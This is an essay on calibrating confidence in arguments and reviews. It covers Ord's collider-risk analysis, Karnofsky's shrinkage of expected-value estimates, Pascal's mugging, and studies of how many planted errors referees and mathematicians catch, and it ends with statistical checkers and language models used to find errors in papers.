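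The other number, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea how high it is for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming so low a value without further argument would be overly bold.

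Their best example can support either side. An earlier safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk from one exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. It did contain a serious flaw, which two other researchers noticed after the machine had been running for five years. It treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. When the two researchers corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' original conclusion was apparently true despite the error they had missed.

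### Confidence inside and outside the argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (2010) distinguishes internal confidence from external confidence. Internal confidence is the probability a model or argument gives for a claim. External confidence is the probability a person should assign to that claim after allowing for the chance that the model or argument is wrong.

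Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is too high to accept as it stands, because programmers introduce serious bugs more often than once in a billion programs. If the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, and the reader knows nothing else about the race, the reader should be about 99.5% confident that the incumbent will win, because without a working model the chance would be 50%. But in a lottery with a billion tickets, a ticket holder can accept odds of one in a billion almost unchanged, because even if the draw is rigged, she has no more reason to think it is rigged for her than for anyone else.

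This suggests a way to think about the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues could not pin down. If an argument fails, a reader should return to whatever they would have believed without it. Someone who had no reason to suspect the collider can put that probability very low, as with the lottery ticket. Ord and colleagues say something similar about dropping a pencil, which might conceivably destroy the world, but no more plausibly than *not* dropping it. Physicists had proposed theories in which the collider could make black holes, so it falls somewhere between the pencil and the election. A thousandth still seems high to me as a starting point for the destruction of the planet, but a different starting point would not justify taking the analysts' own figure at face value.

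Some probabilities are too extreme to accept from almost any starting point. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^−40 at a conference in Oxford. That might be fair as an internal confidence, but as an external one it would require near-certainty that no relevant theory, model or calculation could be wrong in a way that mattered.

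Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability, but its structure is more reassuring than any number. As Ord and colleagues describe it, Mangano and Giddings first argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument applies if the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. The real chance is higher here because the three arguments share authors and much of their physics, but combining arguments in this way is still the most direct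 way to bring external confidence closer to internal confidence.

### Shrinking an impressive estimate

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by treating every beer as if it had started with ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

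Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky objects to donors estimating a charity's expected value by multiplying several guesses and then acting on the result. Such an estimate may be as likely to be too low as too high, but if extraordinary charities are rare, most extraordinarily high estimates will come from bad guesses.

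His proposed correction combines the estimate with a prior, meaning what one believed about such actions beforehand. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of 10. The adjusted value is

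(0 × 1 + 10 × 1/100) / (1 + 1/100) = 0.1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.1

An estimate of 10 has shrunk to about 0.1. With the same prior and smaller errors, more of it survives.

| Standard deviation of the error | What an estimate of 10 becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

If the error is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of X becomes X / (X² + 1). An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 is worth only about 0.01, less than an estimate of 10 with an error of 10. Donors who multiply every rough estimate by, say, 1% to be cautious would still count the estimate of 100 as 1.

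Choosing among several estimates makes the problem worse. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If ten options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. A reader has the same problem when someone shows them only the most persuasive of several arguments.

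In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior fits every case. The objection is strong because a normal prior treats a value ten standard deviations above the mean as practically impossible, so one rough estimate cannot overcome it. If a few actions accomplish thousands of times more than typical ones, the prior should have a much fatter tail, and a high estimate deserves more credit. Karnofsky admits that he cannot write down the right prior for charities and relies partly on intuition, which he acknowledges can be an excuse for believing what one wants to. Even without an exact prior, a rough estimate should move a belief less than a precise one, and an extravagant rough estimate may hardly move it at all.

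Karnofsky also complained that Ord's paper on risk assigns a fixed chance that an argument is wrong and keeps the rest of its result, a method Karnofsky opposes. Their approaches differ less than this suggests, because both move the result of an argument back towards what one believed before. This raises the estimate of a tiny claimed risk and lowers the estimate of an enormous claimed benefit.

### One chain of reasoning or several

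Karnofsky returned to the subject in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person puts everything relevant into one model, makes a best guess for each part, and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives, note which choice each one favors, and weight each by how robust it is, roughly how likely it is to survive further investigation.

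He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might slightly improve the odds that people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both and then applies discounts. They halve the vaccination estimate for optimistic data and halve it again for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space estimate by 95% for its speculative inputs, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such projects. Together, these discounts divide the vaccination estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which it could easily be if it includes everyone who might ever live in space.

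A cluster thinker does the same calculation but treats it as one consideration among several. Because the calculation is so uncertain, they limit its weight, however large the result. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisations and their track records all favour vaccination, so the cluster thinker chooses it.

The best argument for the ceiling is that a single bad input can ruin a long chain. Karnofsky mentions an argument for having one's body frozen after death that depends on ten propositions, each assigned a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if the list left out an unlikely condition, the result would be too high by a factor of tens of thousands. A second argument concerns people who know their judgment is poor. Someone who is drunk and has just reasoned their way to jumping off something high should simply not jump, rather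 than try to correct the calculation.

One drawback of the ceiling is that it can give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "this charity's goal is billions of times more important", which is hard to defend if there is any chance that the second claim is right. The weights are also difficult to explain, so nobody else can check them. Karnofsky recalls resisting several arguments because he had underestimated how much research lay behind them, then later accepting them. One was that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones. He recommends sequence thinking for investigating and discussing a question, and cluster thinking for the final decision.

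A cluster thinker can decline to accept a conclusion without pointing to an error in the argument, although authors often feel that a reviewer who finds no error must accept it. An author can persuade such a reviewer by reaching the same conclusion with a different method or by replacing a guess with a measurement, but not by going through the original argument again more slowly.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

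Some people should perhaps go further and ignore convincing arguments altogether. Alexander defends this position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that he first published in January 2013. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In some fields, unsound arguments convince a certain person about as often as sound ones do.
2. In those fields, the fact that an argument convinces this person is therefore no evidence that it is sound.
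3. People should change their beliefs only in response to evidence.
4. So in those fields this person should keep their existing belief, however good the argument seems.

Alexander bases the first premise on his own experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He broke this cycle by reading other fringe authors, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another. This is a useful test because it requires no knowledge of ancient history. A reader who finds five incompatible theories convincing has been convinced by at least four unsound ones.

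The second premise is the formula for a passed review with the fraction set to 1. Few people are that bad at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, though, and someone who does slightly better than chance should change their mind slightly. Alexander overstates the conclusion when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a clever revisionist was right, because a fraction of 1 leaves a belief unchanged, including any doubt he already had.

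The conclusion also holds only if the existing belief is worth keeping. Alexander falls back on the consensus of professional archaeologists, which seems wise for the Bronze Age. A law student commenting on the essay described a harder case, *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law with one judge dissenting. The student had found the legal and scientific arguments of the time very convincing, and somebody who deferred to the experts would have accepted them. The dissenting judge gave no reasons, so he may have been resisting a bad argument that he could not refute, or he may just have been lucky.

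Alexander ignores only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should ignore arguments in far more cases than he does, but he has no measurements of how often unsound arguments convince them.

### Pascal's mugging

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed man stops Pascal in a dark alley, claims to have magical powers, and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the man is telling the truth, and he values his wallet as much as one happy day. The offer is therefore worth 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days to him, and he hands over the wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger would have made a larger offer. *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022) continues the story.

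Alexander lists the mugging among arguments that the people he knows cannot refute but do not live by. Learned helplessness helps Pascal less here than one would expect, because the mugger has not convinced him of anything. Pascal can ignore the mugger's patter and keep his existing belief that such people are almost certainly lying, and the expected value will still favour paying. To keep his wallet, he has to distrust a different argument, that he should act on expected value even when the probability is minuscule. That distrust is reasonable, but it is a policy about decisions, which "stick with your prior" does not cover.

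Karnofsky's shrinkage formula gives a more specific answer to the mugger. If the offer is worth X and the uncertainty about it is also about X, the adjusted value is just under 1/X. A threat to harm a hundred people is then less worrying than a threat to harm one, and the mugger weakens his case by promising more. This result depends on the normal prior, and Ord's objection mentioned the mugger specifically. With a fatter-tailed prior, the probability might fall more slowly than the promised reward grows, and the mugger's argument would succeed again.

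In Russell's dialogue, a friend called Arnauld suggests that Pascal allow for his own mistakes. Suppose there are two equally common types of mugger, one with a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the other with a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he guesses the higher figure, he overestimates by a factor of about two on average, so he should turn down an offer that seems worth one and a half wallets but still accept one that seems worth a hundred. When he guesses the lower figure, he is probably too pessimistic, so he should plan to accept offers from the muggers who seem *least* trustworthy to him. More realistic models of his errors give larger discounts, but the discount for any given estimate is finite, so a mugger can always offer enough to outweigh it.

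So allowing for error defeats the mugging only if the probability falls fast enough as the promises grow. Otherwise Pascal has to give up another assumption, such as that a billion times as many happy days are a billion times as valuable, or that any probability above zero counts.

People sometimes cite Pascal's mugging to dismiss any warning about a very large disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that higher stakes should lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. A warning that claims a 5% probability can still be wrong, but it is not a case of Pascal's mugging, which depends on a tiny probability.

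### Does this excuse dogmatism?

A policy of ignoring good arguments sounds like dogmatism, which a well-known paradox seems to justify in general. Saul Kripke presented the paradox in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. Harman (1973) published it in *Thought*, and according to Rodrigo Borges, Kripke published his own version only in 2011. The argument is that if I know something is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. Misleading evidence deserves no attention, so once I know something, I can ignore all future evidence against it.

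Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Today I may know that a theorem is true and that any objection to it must be mistaken. If a respected mathematician tells me tomorrow that the third step of the proof fails, I may no longer know that the theorem is true, and so no longer know that the objection is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives another example of losing knowledge without forgetting anything. A professor will give a surprise test on Wednesday or Friday, and if it is on Wednesday, a drug will erase the students' memory of it shortly after class. A student who leaves Wednesday's class without a test knows that it will be on Friday. Ten minutes later she remembers everything correctly but no longer knows this, because her memory would be the same if she had taken the test and the drug.

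This does not fully answer Kripke, who was concerned with what people decide in advance to do about contrary evidence. Somebody could resolve today never to listen to objections, and so never lose the knowledge. Learned helplessness is also a decision made in advance, so the comparison is fair, but Alexander ignores arguments because he does not trust himself to judge them, whereas the dogmatist is sure of his belief. Alexander's distrust gives him just as much reason to ignore clever arguments for the view he already holds, and he should still change that view if the archaeologists change theirs.

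In practice, people may not be so even-handed. The experiments with gun-control tables showed that people read numbers more accurately when they like the result. Someone who says "you can prove anything with arguments" only when they dislike the conclusion is using the saying as an excuse to be dogmatic.

A second worry is that mistakes will survive if everybody defers to the consensus. Alexander accepts this, and is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong. Karnofsky says that promoting a new idea so that others can test it is often worthwhile even if the idea is flawed, while quietly acting on it often is not. *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests that people keep two estimates of how likely a claim is, such as 80% from their own reading of the evidence and 60% after taking account of what their peers think. The first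 is usually more useful to report, because a group that hears only the second counts the shared opinion several times.

This matters especially for reviewers, because their verdicts help to form the consensus that everyone else relies on. If a reviewer cannot judge an argument but passes it because the author is eminent, the argument appears to have been checked when it has not. It would be more honest for the reviewer to say that they could not follow it.

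### Doubting the doubt

If reviewers must allow for their own mistakes, they should presumably also allow for mistakes in that allowance. David Hume described this regress in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, 1.4.1). The rules of mathematics may be certain, but people make errors in applying them, so even a proof gives only a high probability. That probability depends on a judgment of our own reliability, which is also fallible and needs a further judgment, and so on without end. Hume argued that each step adds a new doubt, until nothing remains of the original belief. Russell's Arnauld raises a version of the same problem when he warns Pascal that he might make a mistake in correcting for his mistakes.

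If every new doubt removed 10% of the remaining confidence, twenty-two doubts would leave less than a tenth of the original confidence. But later doubts may be smaller than the first. If successive doubts remove 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on, about 89% of the original confidence remains however long the series continues.

Not every doubt lowers confidence. Suppose I think a reviewer is right 95% of the time, then realise the true figure could be anything from 90% to 100%. If it is as likely to be a given amount above 95% as the same amount below, I should still be 95% confident in her next verdict.

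Ord and colleagues apply this kind of test to their own paper. In their main example, they raised the estimate of a risk from the analysts' figure of one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their whole approach is wrong and the analysts' figure should stand, the risk is 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in ten million. This doubt lowers their estimate by a factor of ten, but the result is still a hundred times the analysts' figure.

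Hume thought no one could follow the regress to its end, because the mind cannot stay convinced by such remote and strained reasoning. He also observed that mathematicians become more confident in a proof each time they go over it, and still more when their friends and then the rest of the learned world approve. How much more confident they should become depends on how often friends and colleagues notice errors, which people can count. If a reviewer passes 7 out of 10 arguments known to be unsound, her true miss rate probably lies between about 40% and 90%. Passing 70 out of 100 would narrow that range to about 60% to 80%.

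## How many errors human reviewers find

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, researchers need arguments whose flaws they already know. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts, sent the manuscripts to their usual referees and counted how many of the errors the referees' reports mentioned.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a report of an invented migraine drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to all 262 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

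A referee who misses two thirds of the errors may still reject the paper, because a single serious error is reason enough. Only 15 of the 203 referees, about 7%, recommended acceptance, while 117 recommended rejection and 67 asked for revisions. The share of referees who missed the problem is therefore 7% if a request for revisions counts as catching it, and about 40% if it doesn't. The second figure seems closer to the truth to me, because the referees who asked for revisions had noticed about three of the ten major errors, and correcting everything they mentioned would still have left about seven.

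In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported a similar trial at another general medical journal, the *BMJ*. They put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 referees, of whom 221 replied. On average the referees commented on two. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, adds in *Peer review*, an editorial on the trial, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

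The trial tested two popular reforms by hiding the authors' names from some referees and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to how many weaknesses referees found, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. However, the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among referees who did not know the authors' names as among the others, although the confidence interval just reaches the value that would mean no difference.

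In the largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 609 *BMJ* referees three papers over several months, each with 9 major and 5 minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a third got no training. On the first paper, the referees found an average of 2.58 of the 9 major errors.

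| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Recommended rejecting second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

In one trial, training helped referees find up to one more error out of nine, but by the third paper, about six months later, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Before the second paper, over 80% of workshop attendees expected their reviews to improve. A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on report quality, though the range of uncertainty was wide.

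The change in verdicts is larger and harder to interpret. Among untrained referees, 24% did not recommend rejecting the second paper, compared with 8% of those who had used the self-taught package. Because every paper in the trial was bad, referees who had merely become stricter would have shown the same improvement as referees who had become better at spotting errors. The trained referees did find more errors, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. None of these trials included a sound manuscript, so there is no false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out how strongly a passed review indicates that a paper is sound.

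### Did the referees simply stop early?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the referees who received the paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled naming three fatal flaws, saying that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offering to look more closely, but the editors never asked her to. She suspects that many referees did the same, in which case the count of reported errors understates how many they could have found. Schroter and colleagues also mention this possibility.

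In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, referees who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the same pattern for the error that referees caught most often, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the referees who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. If referees missed errors mainly because they stopped looking once they had reason to reject, those who rejected papers should have listed few errors. Some referees surely stopped early, but the lenient ones mostly seem to have missed the problems.

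The artificial setting could have distorted the results in other ways. The referees in the training trial knew they were in a study and received no pay, which might have made them careless or unusually careful. A few searched the literature, found the original articles, and either assumed the papers were good or realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder. But results for genuine papers are no better. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real randomised trials.

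Referees also seem to look harder when a paper's result disappoints them. Emerson and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of an invented trial with identical methods and the same planted errors. One version reported that a treatment worked better than the alternative, and the other reported no difference. Referees at two orthopaedic journals recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. They found about twice as many errors in the no-difference version (0.85 on average, against 0.41) and gave the positive version a higher score for its methods. Other researchers have failed to confirm the preference for positive results, so it may not hold everywhere. The finding resembles the experiments with gun-control tables, in which people read numbers more accurately when the correct answer suited them.

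### Students and mathematicians reading proofs

Referees may reasonably disagree about which flaws in a medical paper matter. A short mathematical proof should be easier to judge, because everything needed is on the page. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight American undergraduates four arguments for the simple theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Earlier students had written all four, and only one was a proof.

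One of the bad arguments begins by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3. Its second line, "Then n = 3m", assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, and the rest proves the converse, that if n is divisible by 3 then so is n². Nearly all the algebra is correct, and one student said that she liked this argument and could "see it better than the rest".

On a first reading, the students judged correctly in 15 of 32 cases and were unsure in 9, which the researchers thought no better than chance. By the end of an hour-long interview, they were right in 26 of 32. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, never told them whether an argument was correct, but she asked what they were thinking and kept them reading. One student went from one right answer to four. She had already said of the circular argument, "I think that's a proof", but changed her mind after thinking silently for half a minute.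 At the end, all eight students accepted the genuine proof, so there were no false alarms, but they also accepted the three flawed arguments in 6 of 24 cases, a miss rate of 25%.

Eight students is a very small sample, and they had help from a teacher. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians. Each participant read the arguments alone on a screen while cameras tracked their eyes.

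| Argument | Main problem | Mathematicians who passed it (of 12) | Students who passed it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several wrong equations | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | None, according to Selden and Selden | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Gives no reason for the crucial step | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Leaves its assumptions about limits unstated | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Contains a false statement about primes | 0 | 8 |

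Arguments 1, 4 and 6 have clear mistakes. The students passed them 52% of the time, only slightly less often than the genuine proof (61%). The mathematicians did very well, passing none of them in 36 attempts. However, 36 attempts are too few to rule out a true miss rate of several per cent, and the arguments were much shorter than any in a research journal.

The mathematicians had trouble with false alarms. Five of the twelve rejected a correct half-page proof, which Selden and Selden call "the real thing". One of the five said it had most of the ingredients of a proof but not in the right order. Weber (2008) had already given the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, who agreed unanimously about only two of them, according to Inglis and Alcock. These results suggest that a single expert's rejection is weaker evidence of an error than most authors or readers would assume.

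### What the eye movements showed

The sixth argument is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. According to its fifth line, every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. This is false, since 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. The line doesn't look wrong, so to find the error a reader has to stop and ask why it should be true.

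The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more than the students' did, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. When a line of the sixth argument needed a reason that the text didn't give, the mathematicians were especially likely to return to the line before it, apparently to work out the missing reason, and they did so more than the students. Both groups spent about the same total time on the formulae, roughly six minutes over the whole experiment, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulae, where a proof usually states how one line follows from another.

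Mathematicians do not describe their own reading very accurately. Several of those Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof to get the general idea and then go back for the details. If participants in the eye-tracking study had done this, they would have looked at the last line early, but on average they first looked at it after half of their reading time had passed. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but the recording of her eye movements did not show this. Perhaps people do skim longer proofs, which the experiment did not include. Editors should therefore be a little careful when they ask referees how thoroughly they checked something, because even honest answers may be inaccurate.

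### When experts disagree about a proof

The fifth argument, which split the mathematicians six to six, is about the integral of 1/x. The usual rule for integrating a power of x is

∫ x^k dx = x^(k+1) / (k + 1) + c

and it breaks down at k = −1, where it would require dividing by zero. The argument changes the constant to turn the right-hand side into (x^(k+1) − 1) / (k + 1) + c′, lets k approach −1, and shows that the fraction approaches ln(x). It concludes that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. The conclusion is true. But the argument assumes without saying so that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not true of all functions and needs a reason.

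In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) showed this argument to 109 research mathematicians. About a quarter judged it valid and the rest invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, and most did not change their minds.

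Most of the lenient mathematicians did not change their judgment when somebody pointed out the gap, so they apparently thought that an argument may leave such a gap for its readers to fill. Part of what looks like reviewer error may therefore be a different standard of how much detail a proof needs, although that would not excuse passing the false statement about primes. To calculate a miss rate for the argument with the gap, somebody would first have to decide whose standard is correct.

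In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) found that both students and research mathematicians were more persuaded by an informal argument when they learned that its author was Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, than when the author was anonymous. The argument was that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row, because its digits seem to behave like random digits and an endless random sequence will almost certainly contain any given string. This is a good reason to believe the claim but not a proof, since nobody has proved that the digits of π behave this way.

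The researchers conclude that an author's reputation matters only when readers are already uncertain about an argument. This seems sensible, because Gowers is much less likely than a random author to have overlooked a reason why π might be special. It becomes a problem when a reviewer uses the author's reputation to decide whether a doubtful step is sound, then reports the result as an independent check.

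### Two mechanical checks

Some errors can be found without understanding the argument at all. Results in psychology papers usually appear in a standard format, such as

t(28) = 1.90, p = .03

Here t measures how large a difference is relative to the noise in the data, and 28 is its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it. The recomputed value is .068, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold of .05, although the reported value is.

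The program statcheck finds statistical test results in the text of a paper and recomputes their p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major journals. Half of the papers with results it could read contained at least one p-value that did not match its test. One in eight contained an inconsistency that might have changed whether a result was statistically significant. Referees had passed all these papers, although the check requires only knowing where to look up a p-value.

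The example also shows how the program can be wrong. If the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference in advance, they could have used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to .034 and makes .03 correct. The program searches for phrases such as "one-tailed" to allow for this, but authors do not always include them. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt raised a more serious objection in *Sources of False Positives and False Negatives in the STATCHECK Algorithm* (2016). Researchers who run several tests should often adjust their p-values upwards, because one of many tests may look significant by chance. An adjusted p-value no longer matches its t statistic, so the program is likely to flag it, but it passes p-values that should have been adjusted and were not.

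In a later validation study, the program's developers compared its results with manual checks. Depending on the settings, it caught between 85% and 100% of inconsistent results and correctly passed between 96% and 100% of consistent ones. Because most reported p-values are correct, many of its flags can still be false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 p-values were wrong, the program at its lowest accuracy would flag 85 of them and 36 of the 900 correct ones, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong. In 2016, one of the developers posted automatic reports on some 50,000 papers to a public website, and the German Psychological Society complained that false alarms could damage researchers' reputations.

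The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") is simpler still. Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced it in *The GRIM Test*. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the mean must be a whole number divided by 20. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a paper that reports a mean of 3.47 for those 20 ratings must contain a mistake.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology papers and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of these, 36 reported at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for 21 papers and received it for nine, all of which contained at least one reporting error. This strongly supports the test, although authors who shared their data may differ from those who did not.

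GRIM raises false alarms when a paper leaves out details about its data. If each person's score is the average of three ratings, the 20 participants supply 60 whole numbers, and a mean of 3.47 is possible after all (208 / 60 = 3.467). A participant may also have skipped a question, so that the mean covers only 19 people. The test is useless for large samples, because with more than 100 people and single ratings, every mean to two decimal places is possible. Neither GRIM nor statcheck can show whether the study measured the right thing. Most mistakes they find are probably typing errors, and a paper with an impossible mean can still have a correct conclusion.

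### Kempe's proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe's proof starts from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removes that country, colours the rest of the map with four colours, and puts the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If it has four neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order, he starts from the red neighbour and follows every chain of adjoining red and green countries. If these chains do not reach the green neighbour, he swaps red and green along them, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If they do reach the green neighbour, they separate the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue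 neighbour's side frees blue.

The argument is correct up to this point. The error is in the case of five neighbours, where Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap is safe alone because a wall of coloured countries contains it, but one swap can change the colours in the other's wall. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890 and drew a map of 25 countries on which the method fails. Kempe admitted the mistake but could not repair it. Heawood showed that the rest of the argument still proves that five colours are enough.

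The four-colour theorem is nevertheless true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. So nobody could have exposed Kempe's error by testing his conclusion, because four colours would have been enough for any map. Heawood had to test the method by looking for a map on which the two swaps interfere. The error may also have been hard to spot because each swap is convincing on its own. A reader who checks that each line is plausible can confirm both swaps without asking what happens when one follows the other.

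### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce its results for a course and couldn't. He asked the economists for their data, and they sent him their working spreadsheet.

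Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* that a formula in the spreadsheet, which should have averaged 20 countries, stopped five rows early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also excluded some available years for a few countries and gave each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the debt threshold. New Zealand's single year in the high-debt group, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as Britain's nineteen years, with average growth of 2.4%. After changing all three, they calculated average growth of 2.2% for the high-debt group.

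The spreadsheet error became famous, but it changed the average by only about 0.3 percentage points on its own. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this mistake and defended their weighting, which is a matter of judgment. One can argue that nineteen years in the same country shouldn't count nineteen times as much as one, because they are not independent, but it is hard to justify giving a single bad year in New Zealand as much weight as all nineteen. The corrected figures still show slower growth at high debt than at moderate debt (2.2% against 3.2%), but no collapse at 90%.

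No referee could have found the formula error by reading the article, because the article did not contain the formula. When Herndon could not reproduce the averages, he knew that something was different, but the mistake could have been his own, and he needed the file to find out. The excluded years and the weighting were easier to question without the file, but finding those problems still took three years and someone with a reason to repeat the calculation.

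### Language models that search for errors

Most referees don't have the patience to check the arithmetic in every published paper. A 2024 study warned that black plastic kitchen utensils expose people to a dangerous amount of flame retardant. It multiplied a safe dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight by 60 kilograms and gave the result as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. The estimated exposure of 34,700 nanograms a day therefore looked close to the limit, but was actually less than a tenth of it. Several people later found that a language model could spot the mistake when asked to check the paper, and volunteers started a project to search other papers in the same way.

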